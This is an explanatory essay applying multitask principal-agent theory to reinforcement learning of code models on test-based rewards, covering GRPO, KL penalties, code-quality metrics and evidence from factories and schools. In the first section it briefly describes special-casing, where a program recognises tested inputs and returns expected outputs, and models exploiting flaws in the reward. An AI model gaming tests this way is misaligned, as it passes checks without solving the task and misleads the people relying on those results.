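# Multitask incentive theory and the quality of code from models trained to pass tests

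## Training on tests and the meaning of code quality

Multitask incentive theory is the part of economics that deals with jobs combining tasks the employer can measure with tasks the employer cannot. Its best-known model, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991, predicts when pay for the measured tasks draws a worker's effort away from the others. Developers of large language models now face a similar problem when they teach a model to write software by running its programs against automated tests and rewarding the programs that pass. The tests show whether the code works on the inputs tried, but not whether a colleague could read it or change it a year later.

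### How a model learns from tests

A language model arrives at this stage already able to program, because it has learned to predict text from a large body of code and has usually imitated worked examples as well. The model at that point is the starting model. Reinforcement learning then changes it by trial and error, in a loop of four steps:

1. The developer picks a task, such as "write a function that returns the median of a list", together with tests that call the function and compare its output with the right answer.
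2. The model writes several programs for the same task. Sampling is partly random, so the programs differ.
3. Ordinary software runs each program against the tests and turns the result into a number, the reward.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that the higher-scoring programs become likelier next time and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

The code for step three can be very short. A teaching version in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) saves the program to a file, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 otherwise. A reward that depends only on whether a program passes its tests is a correctness-only reward. A passing program, in turn, is one that passes every test used to score it, whether or not it does what the user wanted. (The gap leaves room for special-casing, where a program recognises the tested inputs and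 returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem.)

Some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed, instead of rewarding only code that passes them all. Both rewards depend only on test results. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) finds that partial credit speeds up early learning but leads to similar final results. In one pair of runs, results under the two rewards differed on only 97 training tasks.

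### GRPO and the KL penalty

Step four needs a standard for what counts as a high score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, takes the standard from the group of programs itself. For each task the model writes $G$ programs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each program receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

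The training runs in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) use groups of eight programs. Suppose two of the eight pass and the reward is all-or-nothing. The mean reward is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.46. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing program an advantage of about 1.62 and each failing program about −0.54. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a program gets that program's advantage, so the variable names and redundant branches of a passing program get the same credit as its algorithm. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards contribute nothing to training. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's engineers sample sixteen attempts per task and filter out such groups.

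The full quantity that training maximises appears in the paper by Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*. With their settings, each token of program $i$ contributes

$$\min\big(c\,A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(c,\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

and the algorithm averages these contributions over the tokens of each program, then over the $G$ programs in the group. Here $c$ is the probability that the updated model gives to the token, divided by the probability under the model that wrote the sample. Multiplying this ratio by the advantage makes it pay to raise the probability of tokens in above-average programs. The clip function holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.28, which takes away the incentive to go too far on one batch: a passing program's tokens bring no further gain once their probability has risen by 28%.

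The last term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the starting model. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, explain it as a guard against the model producing gibberish that exploits a flaw in the reward.

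The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes divergence from the starting model, and it is often small. Robeyns and Aitchison set it at 0.001. If training halves the probability of some token from 0.5 to 0.25, their formula gives a divergence of about 0.31 and a penalty of about 0.0003, which is tiny compared with an advantage of 1.62. Still, the penalty applies to every token, including stylistic choices that don't affect the tests, and no other term in the objective ties those choices to the starting model. Clipping restrains each update but does not limit the cumulative change over hundreds of updates.

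Many recent runs drop the KL penalty. The objective in *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't include one, and *ExecCritic* (2026) sets its coefficient to zero for the agent it trains to write tests. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites observations that KL penalties often hurt this kind of training when the reward is informative enough. But Cursor, which makes a code editor, keeps the penalty for its own model, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

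### What developers reward

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply reinforcement learning to software. Rewards from compiling and running code dominated, while preference rewards, based on human or model judgements, were growing fastest. The survey probably understates how common plain test rewards are, because it left out papers that used a generic success signal without analysing it.

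Reports from 2026 show a range of practice. At one end, *CodeMidas* (2026) describes training with GRPO on 5,545 programming tasks, with 32 attempts per task and a binary reward for execution. This is a clear case of rewarding only correctness. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a similar approach. Its software-engineering model is rewarded for completing the task and penalized for runs that fail to finish and for malformed tool calls, but neither penalty addresses the code's readability.

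Other developers also consider code quality in training, though not always in the reward. The KwaiKAT team writes in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) that passing tests is "necessary but not sufficient", and scores recorded attempts for qualities such as small patches and respect for a repository's conventions before using them as training data. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) first went through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then through a separate stage based on human preferences. Cursor goes further, with a reward that covers correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles, and includes extra terms for coding style. Its researchers add more terms when they see bad habits emerge, such as when the model began leaving long chains of thought in code comments.

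In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi uses a grading model to compare the solutions within a group, including those that pass all the tests. This grading took 12.7% of the larger model's reinforcement learning budget. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) points out that this kind of grading can produce differences in reward even when every program in the group passes.

Extra reward terms can also reduce accuracy, which may be one reason many runs omit them. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), adding a format score to the execution reward lowered one small model's result on the HumanEval benchmark from 53.9 to 48.0.

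Many research runs, and a stage in some commercial training recipes, reward only correctness. None of these reports comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most products also go through other kinds of training, so a tangled function from a finished product is weak evidence about what test rewards do by themselves.

### What counts as quality

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard whose 2023 edition divides the quality of a software product into nine characteristics. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code, applies four of them to source code:

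- Functional suitability is whether the program does what it should. Tests measure it.
- Maintainability is how easily people or models can understand, change and extend the code. Readability is part of it, and so are naming, structure and documentation.
- Performance efficiency is the time and memory the program uses, normally relative to a reference solution.
- Security is freedom from weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

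A correctness-only reward responds mainly to functional suitability. It affects efficiency only because a program that exceeds the time limit scores zero, and it covers security only when the developer writes tests for it, as the Qwen team did for some tasks. It does not directly reward maintainability. In incentive theory, a measured task is a part of the work that the reward responds to, so functional suitability is a measured task here and maintainability is an unmeasured one.

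The two need not move together. Kadam cites a study of C# tasks in which correctness and structural quality were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.075). A small invented case shows how this can happen. The task is to return the median of a non-empty list of numbers, and the tests check that `[3, 1, 2]` gives 2, `[4, 1, 3, 2]` gives 2.5 and `[7]` gives 7. One program reads:

```python
def median(values):
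    ordered = sorted(values)
    mid = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 1:
        return ordered[mid]
    return (ordered[mid - 1] + ordered[mid]) / 2
```

Another reads:

```python
import math

def median(values):
    a = values[:]
    n = 0
    for x in a:
        n = n + 1
    for i in range(n):
        for j in range(n - 1):
            if a[j] > a[j + 1]:
                t = a[j]
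                a[j] = a[j + 1]
                a[j + 1] = t
    if n % 2 == 0:
        r = (a[n // 2 - 1] + a[n // 2]) / 2
    else:
        if n == 1:
            r = a[0]
        else:
            r = a[n // 2]
    return r
```

Both programs solve the general problem and pass the tests. The second imports a library it never uses, counts the list by hand, sorts it with a slow method written out in full, and treats a list of one as a special case for no reason. On three short lists, it still finishes well within any time limit. Each program scores 1.0, and if they are in the same group, they get the same advantage. Robeyns and Aitchison print a solution that also has an unused import, from a model they trained without a reward for quality.

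### Instruments and their blind spots

Saying that the second program is worse, and by how much, requires a metric. The oldest in common use is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function as one plus the number of decision points, such as `if` statements and loops. The clean program scores 2 and the tangled one 7. These scores match a reader's impression, but the metric ignores names and comments and tends to rise with length. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions in which complexity metrics carried little signal once the researchers had controlled for size.

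A static analyser inspects code without running it and reports defects, complexity or breaches of style. Pylint, a common one for Python, would flag the unused import but is unlikely to detect that the nested loops reinvent a built-in function. Different analysers also give different results. On the same generated programs, the security tool Bandit flagged between 28% and 46%, while CodeQL, another security tool, flagged between 9.1% and 17%. An empty file produces no warnings, and Kadam records a case in which deleted code earned a perfect maintainability score, which is a good reason to compare quality only among passing programs.

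Language models asked to grade code, known as model judges, can in principle comment on naming and design, but so far their grades track human opinion poorly. On one benchmark in Kadam's review, model scores for readability correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. In another study, renaming variables or adding comments shifted every judge's verdicts, although the logic of the code had not changed.

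The remaining instrument is human review, against which researchers still check the others. It is expensive, so samples are small, and it often records a first impression. Robeyns and Aitchison showed annotators pairs of short solutions, 159 in all, and asked them to click on the one of higher quality. Annotators can spot clutter this way, but they cannot see what happens when somebody has to extend the code months later, which is the larger part of maintainability. Kadam recommends using several instruments, including at least one that the training did not optimise.

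### Neglect and degradation

Economists call the party who wants work done the principal and the one who does it the agent. The principal sets the terms of pay but sees only part of what the agent does. When a coding model is trained, the developer is like the principal and the model is like the agent, although it is an open question whether a network has anything like effort to divide between tasks. If the developer rewards only passing tests, what happens to the quality of the programs that pass?

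Training a model to pass tests might neglect code quality or degrade it. Under neglect, quality among passing programs stays at the starting model's level because nothing rewards improving it. Under degradation, it falls below that level. Discussions of AI-written code often conflate the two, but they call for different remedies. Neglect means that the reward is missing something, while degradation would mean that the training does harm and that more training would probably do more harm.

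Neglect and degradation also need different evidence. Suppose that 30 of every 100 passing programs from the starting model are tangled. A figure still near 30 after training would indicate neglect, while a rise to 45 would indicate degradation. The total number of tangled programs can grow in both cases because more programs now pass. The trained model may also solve harder tasks with longer solutions, which would raise average complexity even if its code for easy tasks had not changed. A fair comparison therefore uses passing programs written for the same tasks before and after training. Comparing model code with human code, as many studies do, cannot separate the two claims, because the starting model may already have differed from humans in the same way.

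## The Holmström–Milgrom model of effort across several tasks

Employers often pay a fixed wage even where they could measure results and pay for them, and the economic theory of the 1980s had trouble explaining why. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom found an explanation by dropping the assumption that a job consists of a single task. Most jobs involve several, and paying for one changes how the worker treats the others. Holmström and Milgrom illustrated the problem with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and teach the narrow skills that standardized exams cover.

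In the Holmström–Milgrom model, paying for a measured task can make an unmeasured task worse, make it better or leave it unchanged, depending on how the tasks interact.

### The parts of the model

The agent chooses an effort vector $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$, with one number for each task. This effort has a private cost to the agent, $C(t)$, measured in money, and an expected benefit to the principal, $B(t)$. The cost is strictly convex and the benefit strictly concave, so each further unit of effort costs the agent more and adds less benefit for the principal than the one before.

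The principal cannot observe effort and may not be able to observe the benefit either. She has only a set of signals. In the simplest version, the signal for task $i$ is

$$x_i = t_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$. A small variance means that the principal can measure the task well. An infinite variance means that she cannot measure it at all.

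Pay is a fixed salary plus a linear reward for each signal:

$$w = w_0 + a_1 x_1 + \dots + a_n x_n$$

The slope $a_i$ is the reward strength on task $i$, or how much the agent gains for each unit of measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom had justified linear pay in a 1987 paper by showing that if an agent adjusts effort continuously and can watch the results accumulate, the best contract is linear in the final result and leads the agent to work at a constant rate. They therefore considered the model most suitable for piece rates and commissions over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

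The last ingredient is risk aversion. Noise in the signals makes pay uncertain, and the agent would accept a somewhat lower sum to avoid the uncertainty. The coefficient $r$ measures the strength of this dislike. With the utility function in the paper, and with independent errors, the contract is worth as much to the agent as a certain payment of

$$w_0 + \sum_i a_i t_i - C(t) - \tfrac{r}{2}\sum_i a_i^2\sigma_i^2$$

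This is expected pay, minus the cost of effort, minus a charge for risk. The principal keeps the benefit minus expected pay. When we add the two positions together, the payments cancel and leave the joint surplus:

$$B(t) - C(t) - \tfrac{r}{2}\sum_i a_i^2\sigma_i^2$$

The fixed salary only determines how the two parties divide this surplus. An efficient contract sets the reward strengths to make the surplus as large as possible, given that the agent will then choose whatever efforts suit them best.

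What suits the agent is easy to work out. A little more effort on task $i$ brings in $a_i$ per unit and costs $C_i$, the marginal cost (the derivative of $C$ with respect to $t_i$). The agent adds effort while the gain exceeds the cost and stops when they are equal:

$$a_i = C_i(t)$$

This holds for every task that gets some effort. A task without a usable signal has a reward strength of zero, so the agent works on it only until further effort would become a burden.

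That point need not be zero, because Holmström and Milgrom assume that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit and needs an incentive only to go beyond it. Earlier models of a single task usually assumed that nobody works without incentive pay, which was harmless because unpaid effort did not change the best contract. With several tasks, unpaid effort can matter a great deal, because rewarding one task can drive out unpaid effort on another that isn't measured.

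If the tasks don't interact in the agent's costs and the errors are independent, the principal can set each reward separately. The best reward strength is $a_i = B_i/(1 + rC_{ii}\sigma_i^2)$, where $B_i$ is the marginal benefit of task $i$ and $C_{ii}$ is the rate at which its marginal cost rises. The reward should be weaker when the signal is noisy (high $\sigma_i^2$), when the agent dislikes risk (high $r$), and when effort responds little to pay (high $C_{ii}$).

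### Rewarding one task out of two

Now suppose there are two tasks and the principal can measure only task 1. In the teaching example, task 1 is basic skills and task 2 is higher-order thinking. Writing $a$ for the reward on task 1, the agent's two conditions are

$$C_1(t_1,t_2) = a \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_2(t_1,t_2) = 0$$

If the principal raises $a$ slightly, both efforts may change, but the marginal cost of task 2 has to stay at zero. Differentiating that condition gives $C_{12}\,dt_1 + C_{22}\,dt_2 = 0$, and therefore

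$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Since the cost is convex, $C_{22}$ is positive, so the sign of $C_{12}$ determines how a reward for task 1 affects effort on task 2. This cross-derivative measures how effort on task 1 changes the marginal cost of effort on task 2. If it is positive, each hour on basic skills makes an hour on higher-order thinking more costly. The tasks are then substitutes, and the reward reduces effort on task 2. If it is negative, the tasks are complements, and the reward raises effort on both. If it is zero, the reward does not change effort on task 2.

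Differentiating the condition for task 1 shows how strongly the agent responds to the reward:

$$\frac{dt_1}{da} = \frac{1}{C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}}$$

Convexity makes this positive, so effort on the measured task always rises.

The principal can use these two responses to find the best reward. A small increase in $a$ changes the joint surplus in three ways. More effort on task 1 adds its marginal benefit minus its marginal cost, $B_1 - a$. The change in task 2 adds or removes its marginal benefit, $B_2$, with no marginal cost to set against it, because the agent has already taken that cost to zero. The charge for risk grows by $r\sigma_1^2 a$. At the best reward these changes sum to zero:

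$$\Big(B_1 - a - B_2\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}\Big)\frac{dt_1}{da} = r\sigma_1^2 a$$

Solving for $a$ gives the paper's equation 7:

$$a = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

The numerator is the value of another unit of effort on task 1 minus the value of the task 2 effort it displaces. The denominator reduces the reward further to limit the agent's risk. If the tasks are substitutes, the best reward is lower than the value of the measured task alone would justify, and it can be zero or negative if the unmeasured task is valuable enough. If they are complements, the subtraction becomes an addition, and the principal should pay more for task 1 because the reward also increases effort on task 2.

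The cross-derivative in the formula is of the agent's cost, and the formula has no corresponding term for how the tasks combine in the principal's benefit. A principal may need both tasks done well for either to be worth much, yet the agent may still reduce effort on one task to put more into the other.

### A worked example

A simple cost function makes the three cases concrete:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + c\,t_1t_2 - t_1 - t_2$$

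The squared terms make effort increasingly costly. The terms $-t_1$ and $-t_2$ make the first units pleasant, so the agent does some work without a reward. The number $c$, which lies between −1 and 1, is the cross-derivative $C_{12}$. The agent's conditions become $t_1 + c\,t_2 - 1 = a$ and $t_2 + c\,t_1 - 1 = 0$, and their solution is

$$t_1 = \frac{1 - c + a}{1 - c^2}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{1 - c - ca}{1 - c^2}$$

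The table gives the pair $(t_1, t_2)$ for three values of $c$ as the reward on task 1 rises.

| Interaction | $a = 0$ | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, $c = 0.5$ | (0.67, 0.67) | (1.33, 0.33) | (2, 0) |
| Independent, $c = 0$ | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Complements, $c = -0.5$ | (2, 2) | (2.67, 2.33) | (3.33, 2.67) |

The column for $a = 0$ shows the agent's effort without a reward, which is the baseline for judging how the reward affects task 2. When the tasks are independent, effort on task 2 stays at 1, which corresponds to neglect. When they are substitutes, it falls from 0.67 to zero, which corresponds to degradation. Both agents receive the same pay for the same measured task, so the difference comes entirely from their costs of effort.

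If the principal values the tasks equally, so that $B = t_1 + t_2$, and the signal has no noise, Equation 7 reduces to $a = 1 - c$. The best reward is then 0.5 when the tasks are substitutes, 1 when they are independent and 1.5 when they are complements.

When the tasks are substitutes, the joint surplus is 2 without a reward, 2.17 at the best reward of 0.5, and 2 again at a reward of 1, so paying the full value of the measured task gains nothing over a fixed wage. The best reward halves effort on task 2, from 0.67 to 0.33, but the extra work on task 1 is worth more than that loss. If the principal could dictate both efforts, she would choose 1.33 of each, for a surplus of 2.67. No reward on task 1 alone can produce those efforts.

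Noise lowers the best reward further, from 0.5 to about 0.29 when $r\sigma_1^2 = 1$. The best reward also falls as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable. It is zero if task 2 is worth twice as much as task 1, and −0.5, in effect a charge on measured output, if task 2 is worth three times as much.

Equation 7 applies only while the principal wants some effort on both tasks. In this example, once $c$ exceeds 0.6, she does better to pay 1 for task 1 and accept that the agent will abandon task 2, because effort on one task makes the other so much harder that having both done isn't worth it. This conclusion depends on her valuing task 1 even when the agent doesn't do task 2.

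### The home contractor

Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition covers jobs in which the unmeasured task is essential to the principal. For example, a homeowner who hires a contractor to remodel a house can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Delays are common and disruptive, and the parties could agree on a bonus for punctuality, yet few home remodelling contracts include one.

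Keep task 1 as the measured task, timely completion, and task 2 as the unmeasured one. (The paper numbers them the other way round.) The proposition rests on three assumptions:

- The tasks are perfect substitutes. The contractor's cost depends only on total effort, $C(t_1 + t_2)$, so an hour is an hour whatever it goes into.
- The unmeasured task is essential. The benefit rises with both efforts, but $B(t_1, 0) = 0$ for every $t_1$, so a punctual job with no care in it is worthless.
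- The contractor does some work without a bonus. The cost of total effort is lowest at a positive amount, $\bar t$.

Under these conditions, the efficient linear contract is a fixed wage ($a = 0$). The proof compares it with a positive reward and then with a negative one.

With a fixed wage, the contractor works for a total of $\bar t$ and doesn't mind how the time is divided. The homeowner can therefore ask for the division she likes best. The resulting benefit, $B^*$, is positive because $\bar t$ is positive and some of it goes to task 2. The contractor bears no risk, and the joint surplus is $B^* - C(\bar t)$.

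If the reward is positive, the contractor earns money for an hour on task 1 and none for an hour on task 2, though both are equally tiring. The contractor therefore puts all effort into task 1, and the benefit falls to zero. The surplus is then $0 - C(t_1) - \tfrac{r}{2}a^2\sigma_1^2$. This cannot exceed $-C(\bar t)$, because $C$ is smallest at $\bar t$, so it is below $B^* - C(\bar t)$.

With a negative reward, the contractor does none of task 1 and spends at most $\bar t$ on task 2. Under a fixed wage, the homeowner could ask the contractor to spend all of $\bar t$ on task 2 without imposing any risk, so a negative reward cannot make her better off either.

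The result holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Setting $r = 0$ removes the charge for risk, but the positive reward still reduces the benefit to zero because the contractor shifts effort in the same way. Similarly, setting $r = 0$ in Equation 7 makes the denominator 1 but leaves the term for displaced effort.

With a single task, by contrast, the usual reason for weak incentives is the agent's risk aversion. A principal can normally let a risk-neutral agent keep the whole value of the work in return for a fee, so the agent gains from doing it well. But Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if the principal observes that value too poorly, she cannot hand it over, and the incentive problem remains even without risk aversion.

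The result depends on strong assumptions. Perfect substitutability makes even the smallest bonus destructive, while weaker substitution gives a more gradual loss. In the worked example with $c = 0.5$, it takes a reward of 1 to drive effort on task 2 to zero, but with $c = 0.9$ a reward of about 0.11 is enough. The unmeasured task must also be essential, because otherwise the homeowner might reasonably settle for a punctual but careless job. The contractor must do some work without a bonus, or a fixed wage would buy nothing. The proposition also assumes a modest form of goodwill, in that the contractor follows the homeowner's wishes when indifferent.

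The argument does fit some facts about pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing, and that firms using them often monitor quality carefully. Prendergast (1999), reviewing research on incentives in firms, predicts more broadly that employers will avoid explicit performance pay in complex jobs, where workers can shift their activities in many ways. The rest of the 1991 paper extends the model to asset care, job design and limits on outside work.

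### Measures that reward the wrong mix

In the contractor's case, the signal does not reflect the unmeasured task at all. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied the more general case in which pay depends on something other than the principal's objective. He showed that such pay generally falls short of the best possible incentives, even for a risk-neutral agent, and that the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective. In his model, the agent misallocates effort across circumstances, working hard where effort raises the measure and less hard where it would raise only the objective. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this fits their framework, because choosing a different action for each circumstance amounts to choosing an effort vector. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterised performance measures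 by their distortion and risk.

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) adapts Baker's later model to a classroom. A teacher spends time $t_1$ on good teaching and $t_2$ on drilling for the exam. Apart from noise, real learning is $H = f_1t_1 + f_2t_2$ and the test score is $P = g_1t_1 + g_2t_2$. The school observes only the score and pays a bonus of $b$ per point.

An invented example shows the effect of distortion. Suppose an hour of good teaching adds 2 units of learning and 1 point to the score, while an hour of drilling adds 1 unit of learning and 2 points. The cost of spending $t_1$ hours on teaching and $t_2$ on drilling is $\tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2$. With a bonus of $b$ per point, the teacher chooses $t_1 = b$ and $t_2 = 2b$, which is twice as much drilling as teaching at any bonus. Learning minus the cost of effort is $4b - 2.5b^2$, which peaks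 at 1.6 when the bonus is 0.8 and falls to zero when the bonus is 1.6. A school that could set the hours itself would choose two of teaching and one of drilling, for a value of 2.5, so the best bonus achieves 64% of the maximum.

Drilling and good teaching aren't substitutes in this example, because drilling doesn't make good teaching any harder. The bonus even increases good teaching. The waste comes from paying too much for one activity relative to the other, so a distorted measure can do harm without displacing useful work. If the two activities are substitutes, the bonus can also reduce good teaching. Muralidharan and Sundararaman note that it is then easy to construct cases where the best bonus is zero.

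They also explain when a bonus may still be worthwhile. If teachers do little without one, the gain from more total effort can exceed the loss from a worse mix of tasks. And if exam preparation is nearly as good for learning as the best teaching, the mix hardly matters. They suspected that both conditions held in India, where an earlier survey had found 25% of primary teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half engaged in any teaching activity.

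### Evidence from factories and schools

A factory comes close to the theoretical setting if managers can count each worker's output but can't trace mistakes. For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment with 126 workers in five Chinese electronics and clock factories. The workers did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices and fitting parts into clock modules. The factories inspected no more than 5% of the goods from these jobs and kept no record of who had made a faulty one. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check all of them.

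After a baseline round of three to eight hours, each worker completed two rounds of six to eight hours in random order. In one, workers could earn a bonus of about 40% of base pay for output above a target, and in the other they instead received a letter encouraging them to work hard. Compared with the letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%.

The increase in defects looks smaller in the raw averages. The defect rate averaged 0.9% at baseline, 1.2% with only the letter and 1.6% with the bonus, a rise of about a third between the letter and the bonus. The 72.4% comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly observations had no defects, and since zero has no logarithm, the researchers added a tiny number to every rate. This makes going from no defects in an hour to one an enormous proportional change. They report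 that the size of the added number doesn't affect their results, but the averages give a better sense of the scale. Output still rose after subtracting defects, so the bonus may have benefited the factories even as quality fell, much as the best reward does in the worked example.

Faster work could produce more mistakes even if workers were just as careful. The encouraging letter offers some evidence against this explanation. It raised output by about 9% over the baseline. In regressions comparing each worker's results across conditions, the researchers found no significant rise in defects with the letter, but defects did rise when workers could earn more by working faster.

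The effect also depended on how the factories already paid. Among workers on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. Among those already on piece rates, output rose by only 3.7% and the defect rate did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues (2018) draw the same contrast in the published version. They attribute it to workers on piece rates already being close to their limits, so that another reward had little effect. This part of the evidence is weaker because factories chose their own wage systems instead of being assigned them at random. If the model is right, workers on piece rates had already shifted some effort away from quality before the experiment began, so the small further effect doesn't mean that piece rates are harmless.

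Earlier field studies had found little or no diversion of effort. Hong and colleagues suggest that workers in many of them knew that someone was watching quality, even if quality did not affect their pay. In an earlier experiment by Hossain and List at one of the same factories, managers could see the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce it. In a study by Chetty and colleagues, an economics journal paid its referees for meeting a deadline. The referees reported sooner, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. These results suggest that concern for reputation can keep people putting effort into a task that the pay rule ignores.

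*Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) reports an 18-month trial of incentive pay for teachers, Holmstrom and Milgrom's own example, in 234 private schools in Pakistan. Some schools gave every teacher in the trial a 5% raise. Others gave raises of between 0 and 10% according to the teacher's rank within the school. Some of these schools ranked teachers by a manager's judgement, and the rest ranked them by their pupils' progress in tests.

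Both kinds of performance pay raised test scores by 0.09 standard deviations. But test-based pay also lowered pupils' socio-emotional development, including a significant fall in love of learning, and made them more likely to say they wanted to change schools. Pay based on managers' judgement had a small positive effect on socio-emotional development. Classroom recordings showed that under test-based pay, teachers spent five times as much class time on test preparation and used more harsh discipline, such as yelling. The measures of pupils' development come from self-report questionnaires, so they are less objective than the test scores, but the recordings are consistent with them.

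Muralidharan and Sundararaman found no such harm in India. Their trial covered 300 government-run rural primary schools in Andhra Pradesh, 200 of which offered bonuses averaging about 3% of a teacher's annual salary. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They also did better in science and social studies, which carried no bonus. In the working-paper version, Muralidharan and Sundararaman report gains on conceptual as well as mechanical questions. Teacher attendance did not improve much, and the gains seem to have come from more and better teaching by the teachers who were present. In a follow-up, *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan (2011) found larger gains of 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language among pupils whose teachers were eligible for individual bonuses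 throughout the five years of primary school.

The Indian result could mean that the teacher's efforts in the subjects are complements, so that preparing a good mathematics lesson makes the next science lesson easier. It could also mean that children who read and calculate better learn more science from the same teaching, so the teachers need not have put extra effort into science. The trial doesn't separate these explanations, and spare capacity among teachers who had been doing little may also have contributed.

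The unrewarded outcomes in India were also scores on academic tests, while those in Pakistan were attitudes such as love of learning. Work on a rewarded subject is more likely to improve results in another subject than to increase a child's enthusiasm for school. A test on the day can also fail to measure how much pupils retain. A trial in Kenya by Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer found that bonuses raised scores while they were being paid, but that pupils did not keep the gains afterwards. The three economists took this as a sign that teachers had worked for short-term scores at the expense of lasting learning. Muralidharan and Sundararaman are more cautious, because the effects of almost all educational programmes fade when the programmes end.

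## Applying the model to a trained network

In the 1991 model, a reward for one task draws effort away from another only if effort on the first makes effort on the second harder. This happens with teachers and factory workers because they have limited time and get tired. A language model doesn't get tired, so to apply the 1991 model to code, we have to find something in training that takes the place of limited time and energy, and then check whether passing tests and writing clean code compete for it.

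### Matching the parts

| Economic model | Training on tests |
|---|---|
| Principal | The developer |
| Agent | The language model |
| Measured task | Passing the tests |
| Unmeasured task | Maintainability |
| Pay | The reward that steers each update |
| Effort without pay | Habits learned from human code |
| Private cost of effort | Unclear: tokens, capacity or departure from the starting model |

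Most of these pairs fit well. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* similarly treats reward design as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a rule and the other responds to it.

The effort an agent makes without an incentive matters most to whether training can degrade code quality. A model that has learned from human code tends to give variables sensible names and split up long functions, although no test requires it. These habits correspond to the work that the home contractor does for a fixed wage. Without them, code quality would already be at its lowest before the model was trained to pass tests, and that training could not reduce it.

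A developer using GRPO can increase reward strength by training for longer or by lowering the KL coefficient $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the reward ten times as large relative to the KL penalty. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, leaves the advantages unchanged because GRPO standardises rewards within each group.

### Tokens and turns within one attempt

The most literal kind of effort is the work a model does on a single task. Developers cap the number of tokens per attempt and, for agents that use tools, the number of turns. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites a model by Sreenivas and Larson in which an agent's effort can be its token budget.

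Near the token cap, passing tests and tidying code are substitutes, because tokens used for comments or a cleaner rewrite can't be used for debugging. Far from the cap, this tradeoff disappears, because a correctness-only reward gives nothing for unused tokens. Clean code can also take fewer tokens to write. In the first section, the clean median function is six lines long and the tangled one is twenty.

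Tidying a program that already passes the tests might break it, and a reward based only on correctness doesn't increase when the code gets cleaner. This gives the model a reason to leave working code alone even when it has tokens to spare. An agent that can rerun the tests after tidying avoids most of this risk, but rerunning them uses up turns.

On hard tasks, clean structure may instead help a model pass the tests. Each token the model writes depends on the ones before it, so clear names and small functions early in a program can make the later parts easier to get right, especially when the model has to reread its own code many turns later. Passing tests and clean structure are then complements, and a reward for passing would also improve structure.

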